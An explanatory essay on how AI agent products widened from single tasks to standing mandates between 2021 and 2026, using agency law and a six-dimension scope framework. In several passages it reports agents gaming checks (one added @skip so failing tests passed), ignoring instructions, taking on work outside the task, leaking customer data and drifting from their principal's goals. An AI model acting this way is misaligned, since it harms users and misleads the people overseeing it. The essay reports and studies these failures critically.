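# How narrow task assignment in deployment drifts toward open-ended autonomy

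## Agents, tasks and standing mandates

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, with tools that let it run code, edit files, send messages and call other services. Early commercial agents did one job per request and stopped once they had given an answer. Newer agents can also act for a person or company for months, with access to email, calendars and code, and can start work without a new request. Winston Ma, who teaches law at New York University, drew this contrast in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users can tell to manage an inbox for the week and then leave to wake itself on a timer. Ma compares it to a trustee, whose authority continues between instructions.

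An agent with an assigned task and an agent with a standing mandate can use the same model and much of the same software. They differ in the authority people give them. The usual word for this, "autonomous", has several distinct meanings.

### The loop inside an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. Software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a note on which folders it may write to, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the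 command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, at which point the loop stops and control returns to the user.

Suppose a developer asks for a fix to a failing test (a test is a small program that checks whether other code does what it should). The model calls a tool to run the test, reads the error, calls another to open the file named in the error, proposes an edit and has the test run again. When the test passes, the model reports that it has finished. This might take five or six passes through the loop. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the model's context window, which is the most text it can handle at once. Codex avoids this by replacing the history with a shorter version and continuing.

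*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls. In a simple "router", the model picks between paths that a programmer wrote. In a multi-step agent, the model also controls whether the program continues. An ordinary agent therefore already decides when to stop, though a person still starts it, at least in the loop that Bolin describes, which begins with a user's message.

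A run is one stretch of work, from the event that starts it, called the trigger, to the point where it stops. A session is the continuous transcript of messages and tool calls. A harness can accept a human message, a scheduled time or an incoming email as the trigger, and the cycle of prompt, tool call and result stays the same.

### Two kinds of authority

A task assignment is a request from a person, with a stated result and an end. A standing mandate is a lasting authority to pursue a purpose, under which the agent decides when to act and what to do. In both cases, the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. Lawyers argued over a distinction much like the one between tasks and mandates long before software existed.

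American law used to divide human agents into special agents and general agents. Pollitt (1932) collected the cases in *Special Agency*. A special agent had authority for a single act or transaction, such as borrowing a horse, chartering a tug boat or selling a farm. A general agent could do the same kind of thing repeatedly under one authorisation. By Pollitt's day most scholars had abandoned the division. One textbook called it "meaningless and confusing", and a law review note of 1907 argued that every agent has limits and some have more than others.

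Pollitt replied that the label "special agent" still decided cases. In one, an insurer's agent had signed a bond for $21,881.31, although his authority stopped at $15,000. A New Jersey court classed him as a special agent, reasoned that anyone who deals with such an agent must ask how far his authority goes, and found for the insurer. Pollitt thought the court's reasoning was muddled in places. He also had trouble with his own distinction, because one transaction can contain a great many contracts.

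The sceptics had a point that authority comes in degrees, and it applies to AI too. But Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, draws a sharper distinction between instructions and standing rules. An instruction requires the agent to act now, even if, like "handle this", it leaves open which action to take. A standing rule "authorizes but does not command", so the agent has to judge whether anything needs doing at all.

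Ferreira formalises this judgement. Each standing commitment has a level of readiness, λ, which the agent recalculates from the situation, and the commitment can lead to action only when λ exceeds a threshold, ϑ. The threshold rises when action would be risky or intrusive and falls when waiting would do harm. A direct instruction bypasses the competition between commitments. The model is theoretical, with no experiments to support it, and a real product may not compute anything like it. But an agent with standing commitments still needs some way to determine when to act, whereas under a task assignment the person who made the request has already decided that.

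Ferreira uses "mandate" for any revocable record of what an agent may do for its principal, so the term covers single tasks as well as standing mandates. Other writers use the word more narrowly. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a login scheme in which a mandate is a signed statement specifying which services and actions are permitted, whether the agent may delegate its authority, and when the mandate expires. Such a mandate could cover one purchase or a year of purchases.

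OpenClaw's documentation page *Standing orders* is among the most explicit descriptions of standing authority in the full sense. It explains how users can grant an agent "permanent operating authority" so that they no longer have to prompt it for each task. For each programme of work, the user writes down in a file what the agent may do, what triggers the work, which actions need approval and when the agent must stop and ask. The harness loads the file at the start of every session.

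### Six dimensions of scope

Scope, meaning how much an agent is authorized to do, has six dimensions, and an agent can be narrow on some and wide on others.

| Dimension | Question | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts a run? | A person's request | The agent's own decision |
| Duration | How long does the authority last? | Until the agent delivers the result | Until someone revokes it |
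| Access | What can the agent read and change? | One folder, with changes that are easy to undo | Many accounts, with changes that are hard to undo |
| Discretion | What does the agent choose? | How to reach a result that someone else set | Which results to pursue, and in what order |
| Memory | What carries over between runs? | Nothing | A growing record of earlier work |
| Delegation | Who else may do the work? | Nobody | Other agents, which may start further agents |

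Even an agent given a narrow task keeps some discretion over how to do it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent's legal authority always extends beyond its written instructions to whatever the agent reasonably understands it to cover when it acts. The article cites the example of an AI agent that has to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a ticket to Japan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) notes that in everyday use, someone who asks an agent to "fix a piece of code" also hands over most of the decisions about how to fix it.

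Access can be divided more finely than the table shows. Safin and Balta (2026) list five levels in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a paper on regulated settings such as public administration. The agent may work only with text that the user supplies; use safe tools on the local machine; read outside sources; make outside changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts; or make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, so a manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to reverse.

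Designers can also directly limit how far a delegation extends and how long it lasts. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation to agents on contract law, includes one form of delegation that can be passed down a chain only up to a fixed length and another that expires at a set time.

### One coding agent, three instructions

Take a coding agent and give it progressively more to do.

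"Fix this failing test" is a task assignment on every count. A developer makes the request, the stated result is a passing test, and the agent's authority ends when it reports back. The agent needs one repository (the project's store of code) and the ability to run the tests. It chooses how to fix the fault, and it needs no memory of earlier work and no helpers.

The instruction "Every night, take the top bug and open a proposed fix" changes the trigger and the duration. Each run now starts on a schedule, and the arrangement continues until someone cancels it. The agent also needs more access, because it must read the team's ranked list of bugs and use stored credentials when nobody is there to log in for it. Its discretion grows only a little. It takes whichever bug the team ranked first, but the developer who wrote the instruction may never have seen that bug and so had no view on how to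 fix it. Memory and delegation can stay as they were, and the proposed fix waits for a developer to accept it.

This nightly arrangement falls between the two definitions and can fairly be called a "recurring task". The authority lasts, as under a standing mandate, but each run has a stated result and an end, and the agent acts on a schedule. The courts Pollitt describes would have considered the agent a general agent because it repeats the same act under one authorisation.

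"Keep this codebase healthy" is a standing mandate because no result would complete it. The agent has to decide what counts as healthy (fewer crashes, newer libraries, tidier code) and whether anything needs doing today, so the trigger and discretion both move to their wide settings. The other dimensions tend to follow. The agent does better if it can see error reports from the live system and remember which repairs failed last week. When several faults are open at once, it has a reason to hand some of them to subagents, which are agents that it starts and instructs itself. The instruction doesn't cover access, memory or subagents, so a person or the agent has to decide about them.

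Ferreira works through a similar phrase, "take care of my travel". An agent might turn it into standing intentions to monitor and book trips, a cap on spending, a ban on unconfirmed bookings and a preference for punctuality. The agent's interpretation can differ from what the principal meant at this first step, and the difference affects everything the agent does later.

### Hard cases

An agent that spends twelve hours overnight moving a program from one database to another, unwatched, may make hundreds of small choices and has plenty of room to go wrong. It is still carrying out a task assignment rather than a standing mandate, because a person asked for a particular result and the agent's authority ends with that result. Codex's loop treats a request that takes two tool calls and one that takes several hundred in the same way. Older courts sometimes reasoned similarly. In one of Pollitt's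 cases, from Arkansas in 1928, two principals had each sent an agent to the same town to sell a carload of apples. The court held that both were special agents, even though the work involved many separate sales.

A job that only sends a summary every night is harder to classify, because its authority has no end date but covers very little. OpenClaw's own sample standing order is similar. Every Friday at four, the agent compiles a status report and delivers it, and it must not change the source data or send the report externally. OpenClaw classes this as permanent operating authority, which is correct as to duration, but the agent doesn't decide when to act or what to do.

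Ferreira compares a trigger that produces behaviour directly, such as a timer, to a thermostat, because whether, when and how to act are all settled in advance. Ferreira calls the result "triggered" behaviour, which is neither commanded nor proactive. If the timer only wakes the agent to judge whether anything needs doing, whatever the agent does as a result of that judgement counts as proactive, even though the two timers look identical from the outside.

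So the summary job is a recurring task, but its escalation rule is a weak point. The sample order tells the agent to escalate if a figure is more than two standard deviations from normal. OpenClaw's shorter wording for the same job tells it to escalate "if something looks wrong", which leaves the agent to decide every Friday what counts as wrong, without a definition.

Safin and Balta describe an "Autonomous Monitor", an agent that may act at any time but has read-only access. It continuously scans new legislation, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard, but it cannot alter any official record. If it also chooses what deserves a briefing and when, it holds a standing mandate with narrow access. Safin and Balta consider this combination workable even under strict rules, since a wrong action can do little damage.

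Read-only access is less safe than it sounds when an agent also talks to people. Mittal and colleagues record a user's account of an agent that answered a question with real customers' names and reservation times. Such leaks made up 2.5% of the failures in their collection of complaints. An agent that can read widely and post somewhere can disclose information even if it isn't allowed to change records.

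### The user's role and the agent's reach

Most published scales of agent autonomy measure something close to the difference between tasks and mandates, but not that difference itself. The best known scale for current AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy by how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. The paper names five levels after the user's role and illustrates them all with the same model, tools and request to research how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

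As an operator, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and splits the work with it, perhaps keeping the data analysis and handing over the reading. As a consultant, the user comments on the plan and answers the agent's questions but cannot take over the work. As an approver, the user is contacted only when the agent hits an obstacle or needs a sign-off, for example to get a password or confirm the report's format. As an observer, the user gets a finished report and can watch the activity logs, but the only control is an emergency off-switch.

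Grading automation like this is an old idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles to rate agents that organisations build in-house, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely.

The request stays the same from operator to observer. The scale measures how much the user does once work is under way, and provides little information about who started the work or whether the agent's authority continues after it ends. An observer-level agent that writes one report and stops has carried out a task assignment. In one of OpenClaw's examples, by contrast, an agent has continuing charge of a company's social media, but the owner must review every post for the first thirty days. The owner is an approver, even though the agent holds a standing mandate from the first day. Classifying a real deployment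 therefore requires both the user's role and the six dimensions.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice that depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. One with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has the opposite profile. Safin and Balta turn the pair into a map, with the five user roles along one axis and their five steps of access along the other. (They soften the observer, who on their version can still intervene.)

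Safin and Balta disagree with Feng and colleagues about whether designers can set an agent's autonomy and its reach independently. They argue that although this is possible in principle, a person who steps back from a working system also stops catching mistakes, so an agent with more autonomy stays reliable only if its reach shrinks to what the model can handle alone. The argument is plausible, and they illustrate it with two public-sector systems, but their trade-off curves are sketches that they have not yet tested.

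Mitchell and colleagues warn that risks to people grow as users cede control, and they put systems that create and run new code at the top of their autonomy scale. A coding agent does that in a five-minute bug fix. Their fuller definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", which can exclude such a narrow task, but whether a system belongs at the top then depends on what people have authorised it to do.

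### Four changes that look alike

An agent that did one thing in March and does a great deal more in September may have changed in any of four ways.

People may have given the agent wider authority by editing its standing orders, connecting another account or dropping a sign-off. OpenClaw advises users to "start with narrow authority and expand as trust builds". In its social media example, the owner reviews every post for thirty days, then gives standing approval. Ferreira adds that a request outside the mandate, however clearly worded, doesn't widen it unless the principal issues it as an amendment. Many real requests will leave it unclear whether the principal means to amend the mandate.

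Or the agent may have gone beyond its instructions during a run without any change in its authority. Mittal and colleagues gathered 6,623 reports of agents failing their users from 163,487 Reddit posts. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the reports and took on work outside the task in 7.5%. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents do either. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, and the answers were unrelated to how often each failure came up on Reddit. One complaint matches the example of the failing test: "Asked to make failing tests pass, it added @skip and won." The agent had marked the tests so that the computer would skip them, which stayed within the task and met the letter of the request.

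Goal drift is a change in what the agent pursues, during a long run or across many. The agent with the healthy codebase might start by fixing crashes and, months later, be devoted to raising the percentage of code that the tests cover. Every action might still fall within its permissions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, illustrate the general worry with a "Secretary Agent" that handles a researcher's correspondence around the clock, dozens of items an hour. Economists who study delegation assume that human agents have interests of their own. Baum and colleagues instead consider the possibility that an AI agent has "inherited or developed dispositions" that diverge from the agenda its principal set. Their account is philosophical, so it explains what drift would be but doesn't establish how common it is.

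Lastly, the model may have become more capable. Capability is how well an agent performs, usually on benchmark tests, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, follows Feng and colleagues in distinguishing it from autonomy. A better model in the same harness, with the same permissions, has no more authority than the old one. On a narrow task, such as fixing a test, it mostly just finishes faster. But an instruction like "Keep this codebase healthy" sets no upper limit on the work, so a stronger model will find more to do even if nobody has changed its instructions or permissions.

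People also become willing to give a system more autonomy as it grows more capable. One of Safin and Balta's two systems sorts incoming documents for a public body and emails each one to the right department. The design called for an expert to approve every email. As the classifier grew more accurate, the designers left that approval out of the working version and sent only the low-confidence cases to a human, so most emails went out unchecked.

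## How agent products widened their scope, 2021 to 2026

At the start of 2025, most people who used an AI agent requested each job themselves. By December 2026, OpenAI's $20-a-month subscription included an agent with its own computer, access to the user's accounts and instructions to look for useful work without being asked. Anthropic's coding agent had gone from asking a developer before each change to working overnight on Anthropic's servers. The companies dated most of the steps in between, so each dimension of scope can be traced separately.

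A company's announcements record what the company offered and which settings it turned on by default. They are much weaker evidence of how people used the products, and many subscribers probably never scheduled a task. Defaults matter more than features here because they determine what an agent is allowed to do for every user who never changes the settings.

### GitHub Copilot: from a line to an issue

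GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot read the code around the cursor and suggested how the line or function might continue. The programmer pressed a key to accept the suggestion or kept typing to ignore it. This early version wasn't yet an agent because it had no tools, so it could suggest bad code but not run it.

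GitHub added chat to Copilot in 2023. In February 2025 it made a larger change, previewing an "agent mode" in which Copilot could edit several files, run commands and respond to the resulting errors while the programmer sat at the editor. Three months later GitHub introduced a coding agent that could work without the programmer there. A developer assigns it an issue (GitHub's word for a written bug report or request), much as they would to a colleague. The agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change for other people to review.

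In four years, the unit of work had grown from a line of code to an issue. The agent had far more access and choice of method, but it was still carrying out an assigned task, because a person picked the issue and the work ended with a pull request. GitHub also let the agent add code only to branches (separate working copies of the project) that it had created, and required a person to review the result.

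### Claude Code: from permission prompts to night shifts

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. It ran on the developer's own machine in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. By default, it showed a permission prompt and waited for approval before editing a file or running a command that could change something. A developer had to be at the keyboard to answer, so the prompts limited how long the agent could work alone as well as what it could do.

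In March 2026 Anthropic added scheduled tasks. On 14 April it added routines, which run on its own servers, so they work even when the developer's laptop is closed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), a routine can start on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when something happens in a GitHub repository. The first example on the page is almost the same as the nightly bug fix described above, scheduled for 2 a.m.

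Anthropic acknowledges that developers were already doing this with timers and servers they managed themselves. Routines mostly made an existing kind of authority much easier to grant. Some of the suggested uses also go beyond the nightly fix. When a monitoring service raises an alarm, a routine can trace the fault, compare it with recent releases and draft a repair before the engineer on call has opened the alert. Another routine checks each new release of a program and posts a verdict on whether it should go ahead. In both cases, someone has defined in advance what the agent should produce, but nobody requests each run.

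Anthropic capped routines at 5 runs a day on its Pro plan, 15 on Max, and 25 on Team and Enterprise. Customers could pay for more runs, so the caps controlled Anthropic's costs more than they limited the agent's authority. A routine that responds to a pull request keeps one session open for it and receives later comments and failed checks in that session, so the agent can stay involved as long as people are discussing the change.

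On 23 June Anthropic launched Claude Tag, a shared agent in the workplace messaging service Slack that can post without a request. Unlike a nightly routine, it has to decide whether anyone wants to hear from it. Claude Tag therefore expanded both what can prompt an agent to act and how much the agent decides for itself.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would no longer ask a person to approve each action. Instead, an automated classifier checks every tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

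Users who had set a different default kept it, and customers on the Enterprise plan or the API still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed in their organisations.

Auto mode lets an agent work for much longer without a person present, using the same accounts, tools and memory it already had. Anthropic presents this as a benefit because it makes newer models practical to leave running for hours. One customer, the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

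### ChatGPT learns to act, 2022 to 2025

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it acted only in response to a user's message. OpenAI began adding memory in 2024 and introduced scheduled tasks in January 2025, which let ChatGPT deliver a reminder or summary at a set time. ChatGPT could therefore remember earlier conversations and act without a new message before it could do much outside the chat window.

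Later that January, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use websites for tasks such as shopping. About two weeks later it released deep research, which reads widely on the internet and writes a report with citations. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, members of the two teams say they merged the products because people kept giving Operator requests such as "research this trip for me, then book it", and each product could do only half of that.

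The merger also removed a safeguard. Isa Fulford of OpenAI pointed out in the interview that deep research could only read, which limited the harm it could do. An agent that can act might complete its task but do damage along the way. In Fulford's example, a user asks the agent to buy something, and it buys a hundred different options to make sure the user is satisfied.

OpenAI released the combined product, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a virtual computer with two browsers, a terminal and connectors, which are stored links to outside services such as Gmail. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before purchases and other actions with real-world consequences and to refuse bank transfers, and it required users to watch while the agent sent emails. The agent could read an inbox or calendar through connectors, but it could act on those sites only if the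 user logged in through the browser. Users could also set a finished task to repeat, such as a report on company figures every Monday morning.

Even so, Fulford described the product as an agent that takes assignments. "Right now every agent task is initiated by the user", Fulford told Sequoia Capital. In future, Fulford said, the agent should also do things "without you having to even ask", which is close to a definition of the wide setting for the trigger. OpenAI likewise expected to keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

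Another OpenAI executive, Simo, made the same argument later that year in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. Simo wrote that most agents "still need to be told what to do" and that the real breakthrough would come when assistants understood people's goals and helped without a prompt. Simo compared such assistants to the human assistants that wealthy people have always had.

People at OpenAI had described a standing mandate as the goal before the company sold one. The company therefore had a direction in mind, though "drift" fairly describes the experience of a user who accepted one modest update after another.

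The first product to fit Simo's description was Pulse, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list under 25 September 2025. Pulse did research overnight for Pro subscribers and gave them a set of visual summaries once a day. It chose the topics using ChatGPT's memory of them, their past chats and their feedback. It could misjudge what they needed. For example, OpenAI warned that it might offer tips for a project they had already finished. Pulse had wide discretion over what to research but very little power to act on what it found, so a bad choice wasted only a few seconds of the reader's time.

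### ChatGPT gets schedules, events and logins, 2026

The next big step was agents for organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (22 April 2026) describes agents that a team builds once and shares. They run on OpenAI's servers, remember what they have learned, work on a schedule and pick up requests in Slack. One agent at OpenAI answers employees' questions in Slack channels and files a ticket when it finds a new problem. Another prepares much of the month-end accounts. At the software company Rippling, an agent researched sales prospects and posted briefings on every deal, work that had taken salespeople five or six hours a week.

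The builder of a workspace agent could choose whether it had to ask before editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event. The previous summer, OpenAI had made users watch while ChatGPT agent sent an email. The two products aren't quite comparable, because an organisation's administrators could also restrict a workspace agent's tools, inspect its runs and suspend it, which moved control from the person at the screen to people who set rules and look at records.

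The changes for individual users came in smaller steps. OpenAI says Codex got a goal mode on all its main versions on 21 May. The user defines an outcome and the criteria for success, and Codex keeps working towards that outcome. This is still a task assignment, however long it takes, because the criteria determine when the work is finished.

On 17 June OpenAI rebuilt scheduled tasks so that ChatGPT could watch the web and connected apps for changes and notify the user only when something seemed worth reporting. Each task could run at most once an hour, and unattended tasks might pause after a period of inactivity.

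On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was ending Pulse, though Pro users could keep it for another 14 days. Anyone who wanted daily updates after that had to ask ChatGPT to schedule a briefing. This was a small step back towards narrow use, since users now had to set up a service they had previously received without asking.

On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs across apps and files. Its tasks could run once, repeat, respond to a trigger or monitor something continuously. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product, as saying the company wants to build a personal agent that can help "across everything in your life". For organisations on the Enterprise plan, Work stayed off for two weeks and then came on automatically unless an administrator had opted out.

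From 25 August, a new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request could start a task. ChatGPT Work could also use some websites that require a login. The user typed the password, which the model never saw, and the agent then continued with the task, such as renewing a passport or comparing medical costs in an insurer's portal. OpenAI noted that the session might stay signed in, so access granted for one task could remain available for later ones. The agent still asked before it completed a reservation or a payment.

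OpenAI similarly loosened ChatGPT's access to health data. In July it let American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT. From 14 September, new connections followed the user's general setting for plugins, which was "Allow low-risk actions" by default. That default let ChatGPT use the records whenever they seemed relevant, without asking each time, though it would still ask before sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan to a running partner.

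OpenAI explained the new default by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking. That is a reasonable argument for convenience, but up to 30% had not chosen this. New users who would not have chosen it either now have to find the setting to change it.

### Dots

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, which it described in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". An always-on agent keeps its state between runs, and schedules or events can trigger new runs indefinitely. The user gives the dot a goal, connects apps and sets what it may do on its own. OpenAI states in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) that dots "take on ongoing responsibility", wording that describes a standing mandate.

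Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. In one OpenAI demonstration, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one, and the dot waits for approval before placing the order. Keverenge observed that ChatGPT Work could already spend hours on an assignment, but a dot also keeps watch when it has none.

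The dinner example separates discretion from access. The dot decides by itself that dinner is a problem worth solving, but it has no authority to spend money. OpenAI built a similar separation into the launch version. When a dot did background research on its own initiative, it could use only read-only tools. Users could write rules that blocked particular actions or required approval for them, and sensitive tasks such as changing a password were left to the user. OpenAI also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

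Within a month, the dot could interrupt people outside the app. On 28 October, OpenAI began letting American Pro users exchange text messages with their dots, which also sent them unprompted updates. A dot could text only its own user.

In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes opening the dots tab on a phone more or less at random, despite having been sceptical of agents. After a simple setup and with no further input, the dot began sending notifications about things it had noticed, some of which amazed Ortiz. The account shows that a person can acquire an agent with wide discretion without ever deciding what it should look for, though one reporter's delight isn't evidence that the agent is reliable.

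On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its Plus plan worldwide and to Europe, where their release had awaited regulatory approval. This lowered the price of the cheapest personal plan with a dot from $100 to $20 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. With permission, a dot could fill in website logins saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's own password manager. American subscribers could have it check out in online shops through ChatGPT Wallet if they approved each purchase.

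The user must approve every purchase but only has to approve a login once. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password when the login goes through 1Password. This protects the password, but the dot can still do whatever the website and OpenAI's other rules allow until the session ends.

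OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses. According to Keverenge, a user will be able to copy a dot into a scheduling thread and have it find a time that suits everyone. The text-messaging version could contact only its owner, so an email address would significantly widen a dot's access. OpenAI is also working on dots that take notes in meetings and start follow-up work before the meeting ends.

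Some of the tasks described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* have no natural end. One dot watches the household internet bill and looks for a better deal when the price rises. Another helps build a website for a small business and then keeps looking for customers as the business grows. OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", so the user no longer even has to list what to watch.

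The default for large organisations changed too. At launch, dots were off for Enterprise customers until an administrator switched them on. By 2 December, about nine weeks later, they were "enabled by default", according to OpenAI. Ortiz reported instead that this would happen when a free period ended on 13 January 2027, but OpenAI's own page is the better source, and other outlets connect the January dates with payment. oaoage's *dots* (2026) lists Enterprise as already on by default, free until 13 January and billed from the 14th. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) adds that billing was originally due to start on 18 November.

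Competitors have made similar agents. Meta launched Muse a few weeks before dots launched, and Keverenge notes that Muse will watch eBay listings or flag overlooked emails for free. Google's agent is Gemini Spark.

### OpenClaw, which started wide

OpenClaw had no narrow early version. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, published it in November 2025 as a personal project called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026, after Anthropic objected that the name resembled "Claude", and OpenClaw a few days later. By then it was one of the fastest-growing projects on GitHub, and more than 100,000 users had marked it as a favourite.

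The program ran on the user's own computer and took instructions through ordinary messaging apps. It kept its memory in files and woke itself on a timer. The agent could potentially access anything the computer could. On five of the six dimensions, the wide setting was available from the start, and users who wanted narrower limits had to impose them.

Gradual widening therefore reflects how large companies release agents rather than a technical necessity. Ten months before dots, OpenClaw used models that anybody could rent. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to go slower because they answer to regulators and corporate customers and pay to run the models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that dots went first to Pro subscribers because dots need a lot of computing power and a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them.

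OpenClaw may also have led the companies to move faster. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI, where Altman said he would work on the next generation of personal agents. The timing fits, but OpenClaw probably affected the pace more than the direction, since OpenAI's staff had set out the same ambition in summer 2025, before OpenClaw existed.

### Agents that stayed narrower

Customer service seems well suited to keeping an agent within a set task. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, launched Agentforce in autumn 2024. A business that uses it divides the agent's work into topics, such as returns or delivery questions, and gives each topic written instructions and a list of permitted actions. When a request falls outside these limits, the agent can hand the customer to a person.

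Agentforce was broad in some respects from the start. Salesforce advertised agents that could start work when data changed or another program called them, as well as when a customer wrote in, including agents that followed up sales leads at any hour. Later versions connected the agents to Slack and to more outside tools. An Agentforce agent may therefore run for years without a person having to start each task, while the business still decides which problems it handles and how. Its work remains a recurring task, though a very long-running one, as long as the business defines its topics narrowly. A topic such as "keep customers happy" would leave much more for the agent to decide.

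ChatGPT's Finances feature is a clearer case. Between May and October 2026 it gained many more users and access to more of their data, but no new ability to act on their money. In May OpenAI let American Pro users connect their bank accounts and ask questions about their spending, but ChatGPT couldn't move money, pay bills, place trades or file taxes. Over the next five months, OpenAI extended the feature to Plus users and then to free users, and added credit scores, with alerts about new accounts and inquiries. OpenAI did not announce any ability to pay or trade with these expansions.

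Both cases count against the idea that every agent product must become general. In both, a mistake costs a third party money or exposes the company to a claim. When the supplier or its business customer bears the loss, that company has a strong reason to keep the list of permitted actions short.

### The releases side by side

The table lists the main steps and the dimensions each one widened. The last column gives the limits that remained. One of these, approval by a person, concerns the user's role rather than the scope of the agent's authority.

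| Date | Release | Dimensions that widened | Limits that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot | None: it suggests code only | The programmer accepts each suggestion |
| Autumn 2024 | Agentforce | Trigger: data changes and calls from other programs; duration: until the business turns it off | Fixed topics and permitted actions |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Trigger: set times | Messages to the user only |
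| January 2025 | Operator | Access: acts on websites | A person starts each job |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Access: edits files and runs commands | A permission prompt for each change |
| May 2025 | Copilot coding agent | Access: its own environment; discretion: how to resolve a whole issue | People review the pull request |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Access: browser, terminal and connectors; trigger: finished tasks can repeat | Asks before purchases, refuses bank transfers |
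| September 2025 | Pulse | Discretion: chooses topics; memory: draws on past chats | Reads and summarises only |
| November 2025 | OpenClaw, as Clawdbot | Trigger, duration, access, discretion and memory | Whatever the user imposes |
| April 2026 | Claude Code routines | Trigger: schedules and events; duration: until someone cancels | Daily caps on runs |
| April 2026 | ChatGPT workspace agents | Trigger, duration and memory, shared by a team | Optional approvals, administrators' controls |
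| June 2026 | Claude Tag | Trigger and discretion: posts unasked | Works within Slack |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT Work additions | Trigger: new emails and messages; access: websites with a login | Asks before payments and bookings |
| August 2026 | Auto mode as default | None: it removes most permission prompts | A classifier blocks risky actions |
| September 2026 | Dots | Trigger, duration, access, discretion and memory | Unprompted research is read-only |
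| December 2026 | Dots on Plus | Access: saved logins and a wallet | Approval for every purchase |

The agents from GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI gained wider access first. In the first half of 2025 they became able to run code and use websites, though a person still started almost every job. Later, mostly between September 2025 and April 2026, they also began to start without a person and run for longer. These changes required agents reliable enough to be worth running unattended, but not a much better model, since timers are among the oldest devices in computing.

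Agents gained discretion over what to work on late in this period. Pulse chose its own topics in 2025 but could only report on them. Dots combined that freedom with access to thousands of apps, and gained access to the user's logins two months later. For the coding agent, products that could handle "fix this failing test" were ordinary in early 2025, and "take the top bug every night" became possible with a product in April 2026. Products only partly cover "keep this codebase healthy". Codex Security Cloud, which OpenAI released on the same day as dots, checks each new change to a repository for flaws, investigates what it finds and prepares fixes for people to review, but it covers only security.

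Delegation hardly appears in the table because companies rarely present it as something the user grants. It does appear for 16 October 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro so that several agents could work on parts of a task in parallel. Users could follow each agent's progress, but OpenAI presented the update as an improvement to the model and did not ask users for a new permission.

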